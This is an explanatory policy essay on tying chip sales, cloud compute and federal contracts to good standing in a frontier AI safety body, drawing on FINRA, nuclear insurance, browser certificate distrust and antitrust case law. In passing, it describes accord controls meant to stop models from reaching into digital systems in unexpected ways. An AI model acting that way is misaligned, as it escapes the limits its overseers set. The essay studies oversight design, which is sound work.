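# Making compute, cloud services and government contracts depend on membership in an AI safety body

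## Why tie supplies and contracts to membership, and who has proposed it

Frontier developers are firms that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An oversight body sets safety rules for these firms and checks or disciplines its members, but no US federal law requires a developer to join one. An access condition would pressure developers to join by allowing a supplier or buyer to deal with a developer only if it is in good standing with a named oversight body, meaning that it is a member and has not been suspended or expelled. The suppliers are firms that sell or rent out the chips used to train models, and the buyer is the federal government.

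### The firm that stays outside

A voluntary body binds only the firms that join. If it asks members to submit each new model for thirty days of outside testing before release, a member pays for the tests, loses a month of sales and may then have to rework the model. A rival outside the body can release at once and take some of the member's customers. A developer that already tests its models at length gives up little by joining, while one that hardly tests at all would have to change the most and so has the best reason to stay out. This is the holdout problem, in which the rules miss the firms that most need them and put members at a disadvantage.

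Let *c* be a firm's cost of following the rules, *d* the competitive advantage it has if its rivals follow them and it does not, and *b* the value of membership itself, such as reputation or a vote on the rules. The firm joins voluntarily when *b* > *c* + *d*. Since *d* probably grows as more rivals join, the last outsider may be the hardest to recruit. If access to supplies and contracts depends on membership, the firm joins when *b* + *ps* > *c* + *d*, where *s* is the value of what outsiders are denied and *p* is the share of that value the firm cannot replace elsewhere. For a developer that can rent the same chips from a provider outside the scheme, *p* is close to zero and the condition has almost no effect.

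There is some evidence that competition has this effect on AI developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points to Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for new releases because it said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before deployment. Both cases concern promises that a firm had made alone, so they are evidence of competitive pressure but not of firms refusing to join a body. There is less evidence of such refusals. Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, but the Forum has no binding rules to escape, and xAI did sign the voluntary accord that the White House presented in September 2026. No frontier developer has yet had to decide whether to join a body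 with real penalties, which would be a harder test.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described ways to make developers comply with safety standards, from voluntary certification, to regulators with the power to impose penalties, to a licence for developing or deploying a frontier model. It argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient, but added that self-regulatory schemes could build much of the machinery that formal regulation would later need. That is a reason to care how a safety body gets its members, even if the eventual aim is a law.

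### How finance makes brokers join

Most of the current plans copy the self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. In the American model, an SRO works under a government agency. In finance that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has governed markets through SROs since 1934. The SRO for brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). As Thomas describes it, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. It writes the rules on conduct, record-keeping and supervision, subject to SEC approval, and a majority of its directors must come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment and often take a few months. FINRA examines its members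 and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member may appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The feature of FINRA that matters most for the holdout problem is that a brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities, so expulsion ends the business. In the notation above, *p* is nearly 1 and *s* is the whole firm. An AI body without a statute has no such penalty. An expelled developer would lose some committee seats and perhaps some reputation, but it would keep training models. The access condition is an attempt to create a comparable penalty through contracts.

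### Compute, and the three levers

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb puts this at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish the run in a little over 17 days, while 1,000 chips need almost five years. A frontier developer therefore depends on a supplier that can provide tens of thousands of chips.

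Regulators can also use compute to decide which firms a rule should cover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the usual approach is to set a threshold of training compute above which extra scrutiny applies, and to raise it over time so that it covers only a small number of systems. Few companies can manage a training run of that size, and they do so once or twice a year. The burden therefore falls on firms that can afford it, and university laboratories and start-ups are exempt.

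The first lever is access to compute providers, firms that rent out large numbers of AI chips, usually as a cloud service. Before renting a customer enough chips for a frontier training run, a provider would check that the customer was a member in good standing, and it could end the service if the body later expelled the customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that governments can limit rented compute to precise amounts and have it cut off at any time, which they can't do by limiting chip purchases. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, likewise describe compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, though not for a membership body.

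Large developers also own data centres, which a condition on cloud services does not affect. These data centres need chips, so a condition on chip sales could affect them. Chip production is highly concentrated, with TSMC making roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). A seller who dealt only with members could keep a non-member from expanding its data centres. However, a developer that leaves the body after receiving chips still has them.

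A federal agency that bought AI services only from members would deny other developers revenue and the prestige of an official customer, but it would not limit their ability to train models. A developer with enough private customers could decline the government's business. On its own, this condition looks weaker than restricting compute or cloud services, though the government can impose it without persuading any company to cooperate.

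### The direct alternative

Congress could require developers to join directly instead of working through their suppliers, as Thomas proposes. A statute would create a supervising agency, comparable to the SEC, and require every AI company above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member firm would hold a board seat alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and fees from the labs would pay for the staff. The rules would address catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

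In an example Thomas gives, a lab's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so the lab must submit the results of further tests before deploying it. If those results are inadequate, the lab must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the lab deploys it anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the SRO fails to act, the agency could go to court itself. In extreme cases, the SRO could bar the lab from operating.

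Such a law is the better way to deal with holdouts, if a legislature will pass it. It reaches developers regardless of which chips they use or who rents them out, and it does not depend on the goodwill of cloud firms, several of which are themselves developers or big investors in developers. It would also settle an antitrust problem. Thomas notes that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the structure into law. Suppliers who agreed among themselves to turn away non-members would not have that protection. He considers a self-regulatory organization (SRO) the most politically viable route to regulation, since it offers one camp binding rules and the other a part in writing them. He made that assessment in April 2026, and the federal government has since preferred voluntary arrangements.

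Australia is planning a more conventional statute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government announced on 10 November that it would legislate duties for every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The duties include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid notice of incidents. No draft bill exists yet, and the announcement does not specify which companies the law would cover. The plan does not require companies to join a body, so the holdout problem does not arise within Australia.

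The main argument for access conditions is thus that they can be imposed before a legislature acts. Suppliers can require membership in their terms of service, and an agency may be able to require it in its purchase contracts. Both would need a suitable safety body to name, which may not exist.

### What existed by December 2026

The oldest candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counts it as a form of self-regulation, and Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" that lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Google, which is both a developer and a large cloud provider, is a member. Microsoft helped found the Forum in 2023 and Amazon joined in 2024, so the three biggest American cloud firms have all taken part. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, was not a member at that point.

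On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security (Executive Order 14409, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier text and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Under the final order, agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then work with the government under voluntary agreements. According to the National Law Review's summary, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, releasing or distributing AI models.

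That disclaimer governs only how officials may read this one order. It does not stop Congress from creating a licence or a cloud firm from choosing its customers, and its terms cover the making and release of models, not the government's choice of suppliers. However, an agency could not cite the order as its authority for making membership a precondition of release, and the disclaimer is a fair sign of how the administration would receive the idea. The order has no members or signatories, including among cloud firms and chip sellers.

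In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a framework for a new standards body modelled on FINRA. The labs would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. In the central passage, quoted by TechCentral, labs would at first voluntarily share models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. In August Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, as AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported. In December The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse'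 of AI technology* (2026) still described him as DeepMind's chair and said he would give more time to policy.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the framework within a day, though their praise doesn't commit them to anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, modelled on the aviation regulator. Hassabis hopes that labs will want the "frontier" label for its prestige. In the notation above, he is betting on *b*. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that this kind of incentive is enough. TechCentral cites his observation that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The framework also leaves open how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

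By September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was developing Hassabis's proposal with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In the same article, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere complained that the dominant American labs were forming a "cartel". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would launch around the turn of the year. It would set standards for tests before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order to establish it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google is the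 only large cloud provider among the three, and the reports do not mention Nvidia. By early December no reliable news of a launch had appeared.

Nobody has said what enforcement powers the Standards Authority would have, and an access condition could fill that gap. Without government backing, the Authority could do little more than expel a member, so its influence over members would depend on whether anyone outside cared about the expulsion.

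Meanwhile the White House obtained a commitment of its own. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The text, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment;
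- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that broke its promises, because they are public. That would give the government no leverage over a firm that never signed.

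Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for setting up procedures, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for them are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. The reported terms include no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

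Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, though the list for the December meeting names SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. A rule that relied on the signatories to turn away outsiders would therefore include the leading chip seller but only one of the three largest cloud firms. Nvidia also made no promise about its customers, since the four layers concern a company's own models, not the products it sells. Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December for the launch of AI principles under King Charles III, but The National notes that these principles are not designed to shape a regulatory system.

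### The nearest proposals

Proposals that sound alike can require a developer to do quite different things, such as join a body, pass a test or meet a standard. A membership condition applies to the firm for as long as it is a member. A test condition applies to one model at one moment, and a developer that passes owes the tester nothing further until its next model. A standards condition applies to the firm's practices, whoever certifies them. A developer with excellent safeguards that refuses to join the body would keep its cloud service under a rule about standards but lose it under a rule about membership. A member whose latest model fails a test could lose service under a rule about tests while remaining in good standing with the body.

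No published proposal appears to make all three of cloud services, chips and government contracts depend on membership in an oversight body. Several recommend part of that scheme, or the same kind of pressure with a different reward. The table lists the closest proposals, including three models that Thomas discusses as rivals to his own: "regulatory markets", "private governance" and a California bill, SB 813, which was pending when he wrote.

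| Proposal | What is conditional | On what | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory SRO (Thomas) | Operating as a frontier developer | Membership, which the law requires, and obedience to the SRO's rules | The SRO, under a new federal agency |
| "Private governance" (as Thomas describes it) | A shield against liability | Membership in a private body that the government has certified | The private body; the government can withdraw its certificate |
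| SB 813, California (as Thomas describes it) | Liability benefits | Verification by a licensed independent organization | The verifiers, under a state commission |
| "Regulatory markets" (as Thomas describes it) | Deployment of a model | Approval by a licensed auditor | The auditors, under an expert group that the government sets up |
| Hassabis's framework, second stage (TechCentral) | Deployment in the US market | A passed test | Unresolved |
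| Amodei's federal agency (TechCentral) | Release of a model | The agency's judgment that the model is safe | The agency |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Permission to train potentially risky frontier systems | Submission to oversight | A national regulator |
| *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* | Rented compute above a threshold | Checks on who the customer is, with reports on high-risk customers | Compute providers and the US government |
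| Heim and colleagues | Services from compute providers | Compliance with AI regulation | Compute providers, as intermediaries for regulators |
| Australia's planned law (Piper Alderman) | Operating in Australia | Met standards on security, evaluation and incident reports | A new regulator |

Only the proposals in the first two rows depend on membership, and neither uses suppliers. The two proposals that use cloud firms have them apply a government's rules, not a private body's. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has also written a letter on federal procurement. None of these sources proposes the full scheme, and some of their authors might well oppose it, since someone who trusts a public regulator with the power to cut off compute may not trust a group of developers with it.

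The "private governance" model is the most similar to this idea. A developer that joins a certified body receives protection from liability, but if one member's lapse leads the government to decertify the body, every member loses that protection. Members therefore have a reason to choose a strict body and to watch one another. Thomas objects that the model also allows bodies with few members, where peer pressure would be weak, and that a minimum size would be necessary. The objection also applies to access conditions. If a cloud provider accepted membership in any safety body, a developer that refused to join an existing one could quickly qualify by founding its own with two friendly firms and rules that suit it.

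## Writing the rule: what a customer must show and what happens when it cannot

An access condition could be a single sentence in a cloud contract, under which the provider will not start a frontier training run unless the customer, and any company that controls it, is in good standing with a named body on that day. A lawyer would still have to settle what good standing proves, where the provider looks it up, what the provider owes if it gets the answer wrong, and what has to stop the day after a customer loses its standing.

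### What the customer must show

The least a supplier could require is membership alone. The supplier would only have to find the developer's name on a list, which takes no technical knowledge. The list would also be short, since Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. But being listed proves little more than that the developer joined and accepted the body's rules. A firm could join in the morning and rent 100,000 chips that afternoon without changing its safety practices. A suspended firm is also still a member, so it would keep its supplies under this wording.

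Good standing closes that gap at almost no extra cost to the supplier, who reads one more column of the same list. How much it proves depends on how hard the body looks for violations. Suppose that 80% of members follow the rules and that the body finds and suspends a share *r* of those that don't. Among the members still in good standing, the share that follow the rules is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *r*)).

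If the body never suspends anyone, *r* is zero and the answer is 80%, the same as for bare membership. If it catches half of the violators, the answer is 89%, and if it catches nine in ten, the answer is 98%. A supplier can't see *r*, because a register with every firm in good standing looks the same whether all of them behave well or nobody checks.

A current certificate is more direct evidence. An outside auditor compares the developer's practices with a written standard and signs a certificate that lasts for, say, a year. The supplier then has more to check, including which legal entity and data centres the certificate covers and whether the auditor had the authority to issue it. A certificate can also become outdated before it expires, for example if the developer moves its safety staff to product work a month after the audit.

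A passed evaluation is the closest measure of what people worry about, which is how a particular model behaves, but the tests are still crude. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) lists the difficulties: benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and one-time certification fails for systems that change afterwards. A developer renting chips to train a new model also has nothing to submit for testing yet. A pass on its previous model is weak evidence about a larger successor, and tests during training come after the provider has let the run begin. Testing is easier for a government buyer, which can test a finished model before paying for it.

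Membership is therefore the easiest condition to check, but it is also the weakest evidence of safety. Its value depends on what members have agreed to. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies currently decide, release by release, whether to let outsiders examine a model under non-disclosure agreements. A body could require its members to give outsiders this access and suspend any that refused.

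For compute, it is probably best for the body itself to apply the harder requirements. It would grant good standing only to firms with a current certificate and no failed or overdue evaluation, and the supplier would still look up a single status. This also helps with secrecy, since the Council on Foreign Relations expects evaluations to produce findings with national security value, which could not be shown to a cloud firm's sales staff. However, the supplier could not tell how careful the body is.

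US nuclear insurance has combined membership with better evidence in a different way. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. Thomas classes it as a self-regulatory organization (SRO) without government supervision. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company, insures the plants against property damage and decontamination costs. One NEIL policy gave the two-reactor South Texas Project $500 million of cover for the year from October 2001, at a premium of about $1.3 million. Wilson filed the policy with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2002).

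If INPO put the plant in Category 5, the bottom of its scale, the operator had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium on demand. The clause gives no amount, so it is hard to know how much pressure this put on operators. If INPO suspended or cancelled the operator's membership, the operator had five business days to report it to NEIL. The policy ended automatically only if the operator missed that deadline and NEIL did not hear of the change some other way. An operator that reported it kept its cover unless NEIL's board decided to cancel the policy, which took 60 days' notice.

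Under NEIL's 2001 policy, parts of which it has since rewritten, cover did not strictly depend on INPO membership. NEIL wanted to hear about a suspension so that it could make its own decision, and it had nuclear engineers to help. An AI supplier could also reserve the right to decide for itself. But a chip seller has less expertise in judging whether a developer is safe, and the cloud firms with the most expertise are often the developer's competitors.

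### The register of members

The body is the natural choice to keep the register because it is the first to know about a suspension. But it may have reasons to delay recording the suspension of a large member whose fees pay its staff. If a government agency supervises the body, the agency could hold a copy of the register and record the time of each change. Suppliers should not keep their own lists, because a developer might then be listed as in good standing at one cloud firm and suspended at another.

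Each entry needs the developer's legal name, its parents and subsidiaries, its status, the time that status took effect and the services any restriction covers. If an entry left out the subsidiaries, a suspended developer could rent chips through one of them. The accusations belong in a letter to the developer rather than in the entry, because they may be wrong and may describe a weakness that someone else could exploit.

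Suppliers should learn of a change in a customer's membership within a day. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips finish a frontier training run in a little over 17 days. NEIL relied on the operator to report itself within five business days, or one calendar week, in which these chips would complete 40% of the run. If the provider instead checked the customer's membership before each large job and once a day while the job was running, a suspended developer could gain at most a day, or about 6% of the run. The body should also notify suppliers as soon as a membership changes, so that the daily check is only a backup.

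A register that suppliers check this frequently becomes a target for attack. If an attacker took it offline and suppliers treated the lack of a response as a refusal, frontier training at every participating provider would stop. A safer rule would keep the last known status valid for a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The body should also sign its entries cryptographically and keep a log of them, so that a supplier can later prove what it saw.

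### What a supplier owes for a mistake

NEIL and the other plants had a financial reason to care about INPO's opinion. NEIL paid for accidents, and if claims exceeded its funds, it could demand a further premium from every policyholder. The 2001 policy capped this at five times the annual premium. By 2014 the cap was ten times, or $47.85 million for the Texas plant, according to the policy that Clark (2015) sent to the NRC in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*. Captive International's *nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reported that NEIL had never used this power, but each operator still had money at stake in the other plants' safety.

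A cloud provider has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from serving a non-member and normally pays nothing if that firm's model later does harm. Without a penalty, it has little reason to refuse the business.

A penalty for only one kind of mistake has a side effect, though. Let *m* be the supplier's profit on a contract, *F* the penalty for serving a non-member and *W* the damages for refusing a member. The supplier is unsure about a customer and puts the chance that it is a non-member at *x*. If it accepts the customer, it earns *m* and faces an expected penalty of *xF*. If it refuses, it faces expected damages of (1 − *x*)*W*. It does better by refusing when

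*x* > (*m* + *W*) / (*F* + *W*).

If a supplier would make a $10 million profit on a sale, face a $100 million penalty for selling to a non-member and owe no damages for a wrongful refusal, it has a financial reason to refuse anyone who seems more than 10% likely to be a non-member. Damages of $80 million would raise that threshold to 50%. Even with a perfect register, there will be doubtful customers, such as a start-up whose largest investor is a suspended developer, or a reseller that won't name its clients. If suppliers owe no damages for wrongful refusals, these firms will find it hard to rent chips whether or not they are members.

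A safe harbour would cover most cases. A supplier that checked the register on the day of the transaction and followed it would not be liable, and the body would be responsible for any wrong entry. The penalty would apply to suppliers that skipped the check or knew that the customer was acting for someone else. It should rise with the value of the contract, because the largest customers could afford to cover a supplier's fixed fine.

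A private scheme can do only part of this. An AI body can't fine a cloud firm unless the firm has accepted the penalty by contract. The safe harbour has the same limit, because members can agree not to sue a supplier that relied on the register, but a developer that refused to join can still sue.

### Stopping in stages

Browser makers have more than once had to stop trusting a certificate authority whose certificates the public was using every day. Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, and its browser normally shows a full-page warning when someone visits a site with a certificate from any other authority. An authority that loses this trust has little left to sell to public websites.

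In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, which sold them under brands such as VeriSign and GeoTrust. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at them. Google's first idea was to tighten the age limit on Symantec certificates with every release of Chrome, from 33 months in June 2017 to 21 months in September, as the SANS Internet Storm Center reported. After a long public debate, Google put off the first deadline for old certificates from August 2017 to April 2018. The final plan had four steps:

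- Chrome would not trust new certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017.
- In April 2018 it stopped accepting certificates from before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk.
- In October 2018 it began to reject the rest, at first for a small percentage of users and then, over several weeks, for everyone.
- Companies could switch off the block for their own users until 1 January 2019, under an exemption that Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) describes.

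Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell the business to another authority, DigiCert, whose new systems Chrome trusted. Symantec's customers could therefore stay with the same service under a different owner.

Google was quicker with Entrust. In June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting the company's new certificates, after what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described as six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a cut-off date but keep accepting older ones until they expired. Google later postponed the cut-off by eleven days, to 11 November 2024, but only to match a Chrome release. DigiCert, which was trying to win Entrust's customers, listed cut-offs of 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive,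 Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing and said the company was committed to improvement.

An AI rule could copy the distinction between new certificates and those already in use, since a supplier can refuse a new training run without disturbing anyone who uses the developer's existing services. The notice periods are harder to copy, because a suspended developer could use them to finish all the training it had planned. Entrust had 138 days between the announcement and the cut-off. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the example could complete nearly eight frontier training runs, and even NEIL's 60 days would be enough for three. For the condition to have any force, new training has to stop within days, though existing services can have months.

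Existing services may need longer than the websites did. A website owner could buy a replacement certificate from many other authorities, and the new one did the same job. A hospital that built its software around one developer's model can also switch, but another model will behave differently, so the hospital will have to test everything again.

If NEIL's representative asked an operator to take a dangerous machine out of service and the operator refused, NEIL could immediately suspend cover for damage that resulted from the refusal, while the rest of the policy stayed in force. NEIL could suspend all cover without notice if the NRC had suspended the plant's licence or ordered a shutdown. An AI body could likewise have the power to stop one dangerous feature immediately, and leave the sudden closure of a whole service to the government.

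### One suspension, day by day

Suppose Calder Labs, an invented developer, rents 100,000 chips and is five days into a 17-day training run. An older Calder model answers patients' questions for a hospital chain. The body's staff discover that Calder hid the model in training's bad result on a biological-risk test. The older model has no known problem.

| Day | The body and Calder | Training run | Hospital service |
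|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body sends Calder the charge and the evidence. The register does not change. | Continues | Continues |
| 3 | Calder responds at a short hearing on whether training should pause. | Continues | Continues |
| 4 | The panel orders a pause until the full hearing. The body changes the register and alerts suppliers. | The provider gives Calder a day to save its work. | Continues |
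| 5 | Calder prepares its defence. | The provider stops the run, 58% complete. | Continues, with repairs but no new model |
| 14 | After a full hearing, the panel confirms the suspension. Calder has 30 days to disclose its results and pass a new test. | Remains stopped | Continues, with repairs but no new model |
| 26 | Calder passes, and the body restores its good standing. | Resumes from the saved point | Returns to normal |

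If Calder had not passed by day 44, the suspension would have extended to its services, and it could not have taken new customers from that day. Ordinary customers would have had 90 days to leave and the hospitals 180. Calder could appeal after day 14, first within the body and then to a supervising agency or a court, but the run would stay paused unless one of them ordered otherwise.

The pause between days 5 and 14 is the hardest part to justify, because it comes before the full hearing. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $43 million over the nine days. If the body never had to cover such losses when the panel cleared a company, it would have little reason to be careful, but if it always had to pay in full, with a dozen members to fund it, it might never dare to suspend anyone. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to rent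 the chips to other customers during the pause and charge Calder only for those it could not rent out. If the panel then cleared Calder, the body would be liable for that charge up to a cap.

The rule also has to define what counts as a repair. Developers keep training a model after its release, to fix faults or add abilities, and a suspended firm could call almost any work maintenance. A compute limit would make that harder. If Calder could use 1% of the original run's compute for repairs, it would have 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly four hours on all 100,000 chips. That is enough to correct a specific fault but far too little to finish the suspended run.

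### Suppliers who refuse together

Calder gets two hearings. Dropping them would create a legal risk, as a case about telephone lines shows, though someone drafting a rule for a dangerous technology might want to do so.

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas. Neither belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, though both were members of the National Association of Securities Dealers, a forerunner of FINRA. They dealt in bonds and off-exchange shares, which dealers traded by calling one another with prices, so Silver arranged private lines to other dealers, including ten member firms of the Exchange. The Exchange's rules required its approval for the lines to its members, and it gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958. On 12 February 1959 it decided, without warning Silver, that its members must disconnect him. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials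 told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. The lines were gone by early March. Silver claimed that his profits fell as a result, and one of the firms soon stopped operating.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held the Exchange liable under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Exchange and its members had jointly boycotted a competitor by disconnecting a service he needed. The Court reasoned that, without other federal regulation, this would have been illegal per se, meaning that no justification could have saved it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave the Exchange a duty to regulate its members, and the Court accepted that this could include their dealings with outsiders. But the Act excused a boycott only as far as was necessary to make the Act work. Keeping the reasons secret and refusing to hear a reply served none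 of the Act's purposes, so the Court could reject the excuse without deciding whether the Exchange had been right about Silver.

The member firms had not met to discuss him, but on joining they had promised to follow the Exchange's directives, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated that promise as enough to make the refusal collective. Their continued willingness to trade with him by other means made no difference. Cloud firms that agreed in advance to refuse anyone an AI body suspends would be in a similar position, even if they had no opinion about the developer and went on selling it storage. Their position might look worse in one respect, because some of them also compete with the developers they would refuse.

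That was the law in 1963, but a court today might give more weight to the suppliers' market power and to the safety reasons for the scheme. A successful plaintiff can still claim triple damages, so if a court found that an unlawful boycott had caused Calder's $43 million loss, the damages would be about $130 million.

Two justices dissented. They agreed that the boycott would have been illegal in an ordinary business, but thought that the 1934 Act should protect an exchange that acted in good faith to carry out its duties. They objected that the majority's rule would let a swindler collect triple damages from an exchange that cut him off without a hearing, even if the exchange could prove the swindle beyond doubt. They also thought that some cases might call for swift preliminary action, which is a serious objection for AI because a few days of training can matter. The majority replied that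 a hearing could be quick when necessary, and noted that the Exchange already gave one to its own members. Calder's short hearing on day 3 is meant to satisfy both concerns.

A hearing does not by itself make a private boycott lawful. The Exchange had a statute that could have excused its conduct, but it lost because it had not treated Silver fairly. An AI body without such a statute would not have that excuse, however good its hearings were. Fair procedure would make its decisions better and easier to defend, but suppliers who agree among themselves to refuse non-members probably need an act of Congress as well.

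A supplier that acts alone is safer, since American antitrust law generally lets a single firm refuse customers unless it uses the refusal to gain or keep a monopoly. A cloud provider could write good standing into its own terms, consult a public register and decide each case itself. The browser makers are a partial model. Google gave its own reasons for rejecting Entrust, under its own published policy, and the other browser makers used different dates. The Symantec decision is a weaker example because Chromium describes it as a consensus across browsers. Cloud firms that want to show they acted separately should avoid negotiating that kind of common plan.

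A statute could name the body, require suppliers to follow its register and protect those that did. It should also let a government agency review individual suspensions. The SEC had no such power over the Exchange's decision about Silver, and the U.S. Supreme Court said a case with agency review would be different. Thomas would also give the agency the final say on enforcement because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to a private body. But a Congress willing to pass all this could instead require developers to join. Without Congress, each supplier would have to adopt the access condition independently, and a developer could escape it by finding another supplier.

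## Cloud providers: finding the customers who must be members

A register of members helps a cloud provider only if the provider knows which customers to look up. Nearly all of its customers do nothing like frontier training, and a customer that does may buy compute through a subsidiary or describe its work as something else. The provider has to find out who each customer is and who controls it, add up the compute it uses, and distinguish large-model training from other work. It can then check the register and report or refuse a customer that lacks good standing.

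Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a compute provider could play in AI regulation. A securer protects a developer's models and data against theft. A record keeper stores information on who used which machines and for how long. A verifier checks that information, for instance by comparing a customer's stated purpose with the way its chips behave. An enforcer restricts or ends the customer's access. An access condition relies mainly on the last three roles.

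Providers already do much of this, since they keep detailed records for billing and can close an account when a customer breaks the terms of service. But they can't tell which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at its code or data. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that might one day let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. For now, a provider would have to rely on what a developer says about its safety tests.

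### Who the customer is

Know-your-customer rules require a supplier to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it is doing. American banks make such checks to prevent money laundering, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapt the banks' procedure to compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their proposal, the provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and check the answers against government registers. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for and give details of anyone it sublet the chips to.

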